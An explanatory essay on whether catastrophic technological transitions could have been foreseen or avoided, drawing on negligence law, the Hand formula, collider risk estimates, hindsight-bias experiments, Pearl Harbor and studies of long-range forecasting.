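# Could catastrophic technological transitions have been foreseen and avoided?

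## What it means for a technological catastrophe to be foreseeable or avoidable

A catastrophic technological transition, or catastrophic transition for short, is a lasting change in how people live or who holds power that is driven by a technology and kills or gravely harms very many people. Between them, historians, economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied how such changes come about and whether anyone could have foreseen or stopped them.

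The industrialisation of Britain, a standard example, moved a large part of the population into factories and fast-growing towns within a few generations. Mortality rose sharply in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children, as the essay *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* recounts. The essay accepts that later generations gained enormously, but argues that the gains came too late for most of the people who lived through the change.

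The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 was an accident, not a technological transition. Seven people died, and engineers had warned against the launch, but shuttles flew again in 1988 and hardly anyone outside the space programme lived differently afterwards. An accident has a date, an operator and usually somebody who could have stopped it, while a transition may have none of these. The spread of farming, for example, took thousands of years, and there was no single event that anyone could have cancelled to prevent it.

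### Foreseen, foreseeable, avoidable

A harm is *foreseen* if someone predicted it. It is *foreseeable* if a careful person could have predicted it with useful confidence from the evidence available at the time. It is *avoidable* if people alive at the time could have prevented or greatly reduced it through steps open to them. Limiting the evidence to what was available at the time guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it happened.

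A disaster can be foreseen, foreseeable or avoidable without being either of the other two, as an imaginary dam shows. Suppose an astrologer names the day on which the dam will fail, and on that day it is destroyed by an earthquake that no seismologist could have predicted and no builder of the time could have designed for. The flood was foreseen, but it was neither foreseeable nor avoidable. Now suppose instead that gauges show the wall giving way ten minutes before it collapses, but nobody is reading them, and ten minutes is too short to clear the valley. That flood was foreseeable, but it was neither foreseen nor avoidable. Finally, suppose the builders had two cements available at the same price, and the one they picked decayed through a reaction that chemists had not yet discovered. They could have avoided the flood by choosing the other cement, though nobody foresaw it or could have.

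Real cases are usually more mixed. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used Imperial units while NASA's used metric. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites this as an example of an engineering error. Anyone who had compared the two programs could have predicted trouble, and the repair would have cost very little, but the people flying the probe missed the mismatch.

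Blame requires a harm that was both foreseeable and avoidable. It makes little sense to blame a dam's builders for a flaw in the cement that they could not have foreseen, or the people reading its gauges for deaths in a valley they had no time to evacuate. Judges have had to work out what this requirement means in thousands of cases about ordinary accidents.

### The two tests of negligence law

In American law, a person who fails to take reasonable care is negligent. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of accident law quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. The first two depend on what a reasonable person would have anticipated, so a harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant did not foresee it.

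*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that in criminal law, a negligent offender is ordinarily someone who should have been aware of a risk but wasn't, and that some jurisdictions also recognise "conscious negligence", where the person foresaw the harm but believed, or half hoped, that it would not happen.

A reasonable person can be expected to foresee a danger without foreseeing exactly how it will come about. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a case in which a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat caught fire and ignited the fumes. The company argued, correctly, that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. It still lost, because fire was the obvious danger of using gasoline there, and the unusual way it started made no difference.

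The same reasoning helps with technologies, up to a point. A harm can be foreseeable even if a forecaster can't say how it will happen. But a warning that a new machine may somehow do great harm is much weaker evidence than gasoline beside a flame, which is a well-understood danger.

Foreseeing a danger does not by itself oblige anyone to remove it, since some precautions cost more than they are worth. Lawyers make that judgment with the Hand formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit federal appeals court about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug crew in New York harbour readjusted the lines on a row of barges, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left twenty-one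 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so she sank with her cargo of flour.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping a precaution if B is less than P times L. Hand said the algebra would "possibly" make the idea clearer, and he put no numbers into it. He reasoned that barges were constantly shifting about in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner should have expected careless work and kept a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

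Some invented numbers make the rule concrete. Say an unattended barge in that harbour has a 1 in 500 chance of sinking on any given day, the loss would be $50,000, and a bargee costs $10 a day. The expected loss is $50,000 ÷ 500 = $100, ten times the wage, so the owner must pay for the bargee. In a quiet creek where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss drops to $5 and the bargee may go ashore. (This assumes that his presence would save the barge every time. Strictly, the comparison is between the burden and the *reduction* in expected loss.)

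Even with good numbers, people can disagree about which costs count toward the burden of a precaution. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm. Under the usual formula, the driver must slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also costs patients care worth $480, which the formula leaves out. Including it raises the cost to $530, more than the $500 saved. With a technology on the scale of steam power, most of the cost of holding back would have fallen on people who owned no engines and, like the patients, would be left out of the calculation.

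### Where the formula breaks down

Barge owners can look up how often barges sink, but nobody has such a record for losses on the scale of a civilisation. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) works through what happens when a court applies the formula without one. It considers the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

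If the loss of everything counts as infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Two physicists who had studied the danger found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could fairly mean a probability of zero or of one in a trillion. Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero if the probability is zero, so CERN may go ahead. But if the probability is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and no benefit could justify switching the machine on.

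Even when the planet is given a finite value, the result of a cost-benefit calculation can depend on which plausible inputs are chosen. The American judge Richard Posner did such a calculation for an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued a life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations, giving $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million. Given research benefits of $2.1 billion and costs of $1.7 billion, the project had a net loss of $100 million. Johnson used numbers that were no less plausible, $3.0 billion in benefits and $35,000 a life, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

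Johnson's calculation seems to contain a slip. He puts the new loss at $180 trillion, which leaves out Posner's doubling for future generations. With the doubling, the loss is about $350 trillion and the project comes out ahead by some $950 million. His point still holds, and either of his two changes alone would have turned Posner's net loss into a net gain.

The $35,000 change is small. Economists infer a value of $5 million per life from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work, which puts the loss at $30 quadrillion. Counting every year of life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raises the loss to nearly $4 septillion. At the other extreme, the common law awards a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself, so by that standard everyone dying quickly might count as no loss.

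The probability is in no better shape than the loss. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, ¬A for its being flawed, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the figure in the report. Lowering the report's figure would barely change that total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. Under the same assumptions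 about flawed arguments, the total would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The history of the Large Hadron Collider also suggests that safety arguments can fail. In 1999 the argument was that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider could, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, but a respected specialist questioned it in 2004 and CERN stopped basing its safety case on it. A new argument, based on the survival of certain stars, followed in 2008. The collider has since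 run for years without harm, as nearly all physicists expected, but its safe operation does not show whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, however, that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment. When doing nothing is one of the options, someone has to choose on whatever evidence there is. That seems right, and it suggests a modest use for the formula, which can settle whether a precaution was worth its cost when all plausible numbers give the same answer. It adds nothing to the guesses when the answer changes from one reasonable guess to the next, as it did for the collider on Long Island.

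Avoiding a catastrophic transition may mean not building the technology at all. Yet according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, current American law does not treat declining to build or deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution, so victims cannot fault a company for failing to take it. The same essay notes that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible before it had paid its victims. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, adds that liability handles such losses badly if smaller "warning shots" are unlikely to come first.

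### Four conditions for avoidance

Negligence law also deals with one defendant at a time, but a transition involves many people, and one careful owner among a thousand careless ones changes little. People can avoid a catastrophic transition on purpose only if evidence of the danger exists in time, those with power believe it, the actors agree on restraint and keep to it, and the restraint works.

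The chance that all of this happens is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(avoidance) = P(evidence) × P(belief | evidence) × P(restraint | evidence and belief) × P(success | evidence, belief and restraint)

Ord and colleagues do the same for a narrower question, splitting the chance that a scientific argument is sound into the chances that its theory, model and calculations are each correct.

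This example uses invented figures. Out of 1,000 dangerous technologies, evidence of the danger appears in time for 700. The people with power believe the evidence in half of those cases (350). In 40 percent of those (140), the actors agree on restraint and keep to it, and in 60 percent of those (84), the restraint works. Restraint therefore works for only about one in twelve of the technologies, even though each step has at least a 40 percent chance of success.

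| Invented scenario | Evidence | Belief | Restraint | Success | Chance of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.084 |
| Evidence always arrives in time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Restraint becomes twice as likely | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.168 |
| Evidence always arrives, and is more convincing | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.168 |
| Evidence always arrives, and sets off a race | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

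Perfect prediction raises the chance only from 0.084 to 0.12, while doubling the chance of restraint raises it to 0.168. Because the factors are multiplied, the result grows in proportion to the factor that improves, and prediction, already at 0.7, has little room to grow. Better prediction may therefore not be the most useful improvement, though it might still require the fewest resources, which this calculation does not include.

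A transition can be avoidable and still have only a small chance of being avoided. "Avoidable" means that people could have taken steps to avoid it. The chance of avoiding it is the probability that they would have taken those steps, multiplied by the probability that the steps would then have worked.

The chain's main weakness is that its conditions interact, as the last two rows of the table show. Evidence good enough to arrive every time would probably also be more convincing. If it raised the chance of belief from 0.5 to 0.7, better prediction would help exactly as much as doubling the chance of restraint. Better prediction can also do harm, because evidence that a weapon will be devastating is also evidence that it will work. In the case of the atomic bomb, that knowledge helped start the effort to build one. If perfect evidence halved the chance of restraint, people would be worse off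 than with patchy evidence.

The chain also leaves out harms that people escape by accident. Builders who happen to buy the sound cement avoid the flood without evidence or agreement, so the true chance of escape is somewhat higher than the product of the chain's probabilities.

The chain also treats avoidance as all or nothing, but in history it has mostly been partial. London's sewers and the Public Health Act of 1875 came after decades of excess deaths and did not prevent the industrial transition, but sanitation lowered the death rate. On the invented figures above, a measure certain to cut a disaster's death toll by 30 percent would save more lives on average than one with an 8.4 percent chance of preventing the disaster.

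## How hindsight distorts judgments about what people could have known

Anyone who asks whether a past harm was foreseeable already knows that it happened, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. In 1931 a New Jersey court punished the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the stock market crash of 1929. The court wrote that it was common knowledge, even among the general public, "that a crash was almost sure to occur". That can hardly be right, because people who were almost sure of a crash would have sold, and prices would have fallen sooner. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) cites the ruling as a clear example of hindsight bias.

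### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments, published as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that Britain began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage gave some reason to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were few, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited them, while the older British commanders had only fought on the plains.

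Fischhoff then asked for the probability of each of four outcomes. One group had no information about how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups had false information.

| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, no outcome given | Average estimate by students told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
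| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

He made 24 such comparisons with other events and other students. In all 24, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

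Fischhoff conceded that some of this could be sensible learning. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 50 to 60 percent after they win a fifth. The mistake is to assume people knew this before the fifth war ended. So he asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in a third experiment he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know it. Being told an outcome still raised students' estimates of its probability by 9.2 points in one experiment and 8.7 in the other. A historian who asks what people in 1814 ought to have expected faces much the same task.

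Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. Documents written before an event are therefore better evidence of foresight than memoirs.

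### The size of the bias

Psychologists usually report hindsight bias as *d*, the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the typical spread of estimates within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that size, if estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than a person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for general facts, than for other material.

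Recent replications have had conflicting results. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists them in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in its register. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the planned comparisons, and a *d* of only 0.12 after pooling them. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but the summaries of that study and the Brazilian one are so similar that the two may come from a single project.

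In the study *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual hindsight bias, although their memories of their own forecasts still shifted towards what had happened. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin describes a 2026 survey of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results neither more nor less expected afterwards than the others did. Blank and colleagues, who ran the survey, now think psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is.

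Nobody has measured hindsight bias for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and studies of smaller events don't clearly show how large it would be. Conklin cites legal research in which the bias grew with the severity of the harm, whereas Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. It seems safest to expect a moderate bias on average, with considerable variation between cases.

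Even a moderate bias can change a verdict when the evidence is close to the threshold for liability. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) used a hypothetical case based on the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss. A city could pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the watchman was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8 percent of them.

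Some of the 76 Stanford students in the experiment heard this evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24 percent of them would have hired the watchman. Others heard nearly identical testimony at a trial after a flood and were told to consider only what the city had known at the time. Of these, 57.7 percent held the city liable. People are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting, which may account for part of the gap. But real defendants face trials too, so the result would be just as unfair to them.

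### Whether instructions correct it

Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group an extra instruction, in which the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The instruction made almost no difference, and 56.0 percent of the group still held the city liable.

Conklin thought such instructions came too late. He recruited 132 people online and warned half of them about hindsight before they read about a prank or a political rally that ended badly. Those who were warned estimated the likelihood of injury at 41.9 percent on average, compared with 56.0 percent for those who weren't. The result is encouraging, but Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether 41.9 percent is accurate, still too high, or too low because the warning made people overcorrect.

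Most other evidence is less hopeful. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. Several experiments have reduced it by making people write down reasons why something else could have happened, which takes more effort than hearing a judge recommend doing so. But Conklin mentions a study in which considering alternative outcomes made no difference to practising judges.

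People may show hindsight bias because they don't want to ignore the outcome. In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) gave people the correct answer to a question and asked them to estimate how others would respond. About 70 percent thought using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, and in a further experiment only those who had said they would use it showed the bias. If this holds more widely, historians need a reason to ignore the outcome and a method for doing so more than they need a reminder that the bias exists.

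### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's work owed much to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who examined in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 came as a surprise. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. To a reader who knows about the attack, the request looks like preparation for bombing.

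Wohlstetter called clues that point to the coming event *signals*, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around them *noise*. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Tokyo was asking about the ships there, but it was also asking, in less detail, about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Japanese convoys were heading for Southeast Asia, which Japan did attack, and some officials in Washington expected a strike on Soviet Siberia. On 27 November the Navy sent Hawaii a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets.

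The noise that obscures a warning could be accurate information about something else. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu picked up the Japanese planes nearly an hour before the first bombs fell. The lieutenant who took their call told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers from California, which were in fact on their way.

Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". She advised accepting the uncertainty and making plans that work in spite of it, and did not conclude that better analysts would have removed it.

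### The prophets people remember

In a 1924 report, Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, an American champion of air power, predicted a Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor, and admirers still cite him as a prophet. They less often mention that he thought aircraft carriers would be of little use in such an attack, when in fact the Japanese used six.

Forgetting wrong predictions altogether distorts the record much more, as an invented example shows. Suppose people suspect 1,000 dangers, 20 of which are real. They warn about 16 of the real dangers and 98 of the other 980.

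| | Warning given | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No real danger | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Historians write about the 20 disasters and find that somebody had warned of 16 of them, or 80 percent. Officials deciding whether to act on a warning needed to know how likely it was to be true, and only 16 of the 114 warnings they received, or 14 percent, were. It is easy to confuse the two figures and conclude that warnings were 80 percent reliable and that officials were fools to ignore them.

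Warnings with a success rate of 14 percent are still useful, because they raise the probability of a real danger from 2 percent to 14 percent. Suppose that a precaution always works and costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. Acting on all 114 warnings then costs as much as 11.4 disasters and prevents 16, so the officials should act. If each precaution costs a fifth of the loss, the total rises to 22.8 disasters and they should not. Whether they were right to ignore the warnings therefore depends on the cost of precautions as well as the share of false alarms.

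Real records are harder to interpret than the table. When people act on a true warning and prevent the disaster, later readers may mistake the warning for a false alarm and underrate the people who gave it. Luck can also make people who give warnings seem more skilled than they were. If 200 commentators each pick one of the next 20 years at random for a market crash, and the crash comes in one of those years, about ten will have picked the right year.

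### A fair way to judge a past case

Judging a past decision fairly requires recovering how the choice looked to the people who made it. The following five steps, applied here to Pearl Harbor, help do that.

1. Fix a date on which somebody could still have acted, and leave out everything that came to light later. A reasonable choice is 27 November 1941, the day of the war warning.
2. List who knew what. Washington had the message about the ships in the harbour. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii, had not seen it, so the statement that "the Americans knew" is true of some officers and false of him.
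3. Include the failed predictions of the same period. General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, expected sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets from the air.
4. Name the decision that could have changed. "Being more alert" is too vague. Washington could have sent Kimmel the message, and Short could have spread out his aircraft.
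5. Ask what would then have followed. Short would probably have lost fewer aircraft. The effect of sending the fleet to sea is much less certain. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took over the fleet that December, later argued that the Japanese would have sunk it in deep water, with many more deaths and no chance of raising the ships.

The list of failed predictions guards against remembering only the people who were right, and the fixed date guards against hindsight. The last step has no similar safeguard, because nobody can rerun 1941 with one decision changed.

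### Close calls and prior theories

A *close-call counterfactual* is a claim that some small change would have led to a very different outcome. In Sarajevo in June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. If the driver had been better briefed, Franz Ferdinand might have lived. Whether Europe would then have escaped the First World War depends on what caused the war. A historian who blames the alliances and the arms race will think another crisis would have set it off. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who gives the assassination a larger role, thinks peace could have lasted.

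The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed standards for counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual states clearly what changes and what follows, and alters as little known history as possible. Its assumptions must be consistent with one another and with well-supported theories and statistics. It should also have other implications that historians can check. For instance, if the alliances made war in 1914 nearly certain, earlier crises between the same powers should have come close to war.

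These standards leave room for disagreement, because people differ over which theories are well supported. For *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists in world politics about historical turning points. The specialists tended to reject claims that events had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened a general theory they held. Those who trusted nuclear deterrence, for example, were less willing to believe that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had nearly ended in war. They may be right, but their judgment that war was never close rests partly on the theory, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

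Tetlock and Lebow also found the opposite error. When specialists considered separately each way the missile crisis could have turned violent, they gave war a higher total probability than when they considered it as a single possibility. Their probabilities for peace and war could then add up to more than 100 percent. For example, someone might put peace at 75 percent, a local clash at 20, a wider conventional war at 12 and a nuclear war at 8. These add up to 115 percent, so at least one figure is too high.

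Writing down alternative outcomes has also reduced hindsight bias in some experiments. It can evidently overcorrect, though, because a vivid story about how things might have gone differently makes that outcome seem more likely. A sensible check is to describe the actual outcome in as much detail as the alternatives and make sure the probabilities of all the outcomes sum to 100 percent. It also helps to have someone with a rival theory do the same and compare the answers.

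### When "nobody could have known" is an excuse

Too much worry about hindsight leads us to excuse people who ignored good evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the students at their planning meeting may have been the biased ones, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. They call this tendency foresight bias. Those responsible for a disaster also have an interest in calling it unforeseeable.

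In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in jail for manslaughter over the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, which killed about 300 people. An appeal court later cleared the scientists, and *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) treats the original verdict as hindsight bias. The prosecutors had argued that the group assessed the risk carelessly and reassured residents who might otherwise have slept outdoors. No seismologist could have predicted the day of the earthquake, but the prosecutors hadn't claimed otherwise, so this doesn't settle whether their charge was justified.

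Lack of evidence is also a weak excuse if people lacked it only because they had not looked. In the example of the dam whose gauges nobody read, the operators' ignorance would be no defence if reading the gauges would have given them a day's notice, although ten minutes' notice would have been too little to save the valley.

The date of the attack on Pearl Harbor was hard to foresee, but the kind of attack was not. In March 1941 two senior air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers, and that a dawn raid might achieve complete surprise. Even without a date, their report gave Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, a reason to keep his aircraft apart. Doing so would have made them harder to guard against saboteurs but would have had few other drawbacks.

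## How far ahead people can forecast

Martin and Bellinger wrote their warning less than a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor. A technological transition can take decades, and people who want to prevent one may need decades of notice. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast that far ahead.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes two camps. Sceptics think long-range forecasting is hopeless because small differences grow. A tiny error in the starting data ruins a weather simulation within weeks, and societies may be just as sensitive. Sceptics therefore attribute a forecaster's success over decades to luck. The other camp, the meliorists, expects some long-range outcomes to be partly predictable. For example, engineers cannot say when a house will slide down a hill, but they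 can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

The two camps disagree about forecasts that look years or decades ahead, but both accept that some forecasts over much shorter or longer timescales are easy. The political scientist Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), notes that we can usually predict what a person will do tomorrow, and can also predict that the continents will one day rejoin.

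Sceptics of long-range forecasting often cite Tetlock himself, who wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". But accuracy can decline towards chance and still be well above it. Luke Muehlhauser checked the published scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found a smaller drop than the phrase had led him to expect.

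### Why old forecasts teach so little

One way to find out how far ahead people can forecast is to check what they predicted decades ago. Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had done this and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check (the true figure was about 370). But a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is too vague, because the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no count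 for 2000 itself.

It is also hard to tell how much skill a correct forecast took. Anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To detect skill, you need to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, and Muehlhauser rarely found such a comparison. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

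Even with good scores, hardly any studies could show which methods had made forecasters accurate. Muehlhauser also wanted to know how far to trust his own organisation's forecasts, but scores for the old forecasts might not apply to these, which differed in both subject and method.

### Two readings of the futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) used a simpler method. He asked a research firm, Arb, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their stories, so their fame doesn't show that they forecast well. Arb searched 475 files of their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted the predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake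 in whether such claims should be taken seriously.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected cars to float a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's harder to judge and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine".

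The software engineer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite view. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Yet a widely repeated article had given Kurzweil 86 percent on the same list of predictions. Other assessors, whom Karnofsky cites, scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019.

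Luu's explanation of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than the percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from a fall in early deaths, which could not continue indefinitely. Kurzweil likewise assumed that past gains in computer chips would continue, even though engineers in the industry already expected them to slow.

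The forecasters who did better in Luu's comparison, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, knew one field very well. However, Luu chose them from memory after every futurist on his list had done badly. This could bias the comparison, as he acknowledges, because forecasters who were right are easier to remember.

Karnofsky and Luu scored different people by different standards, so both could be right about the predictions they read. Neither had probabilities for those predictions, and a hit rate means little without them. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, shows the difficulty. According to Open Philanthropy, a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of its 100 technology forecasts accurate.

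The usual way to take confidence into account is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A person who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

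If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their forecasts a 45 percent chance, their average Brier score would have been about 0.25. Muehlhauser interprets them as 90 to 95 percent confident. At 90 percent, their average would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than guessing. Karnofsky thinks that forecasters like them were overconfident but still had interesting things to say. That is plausible, but to test it you would need to know how likely other people at the time thought their predictions were.

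### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues had forecasts stated as probabilities, and other people's forecasts to compare them with. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

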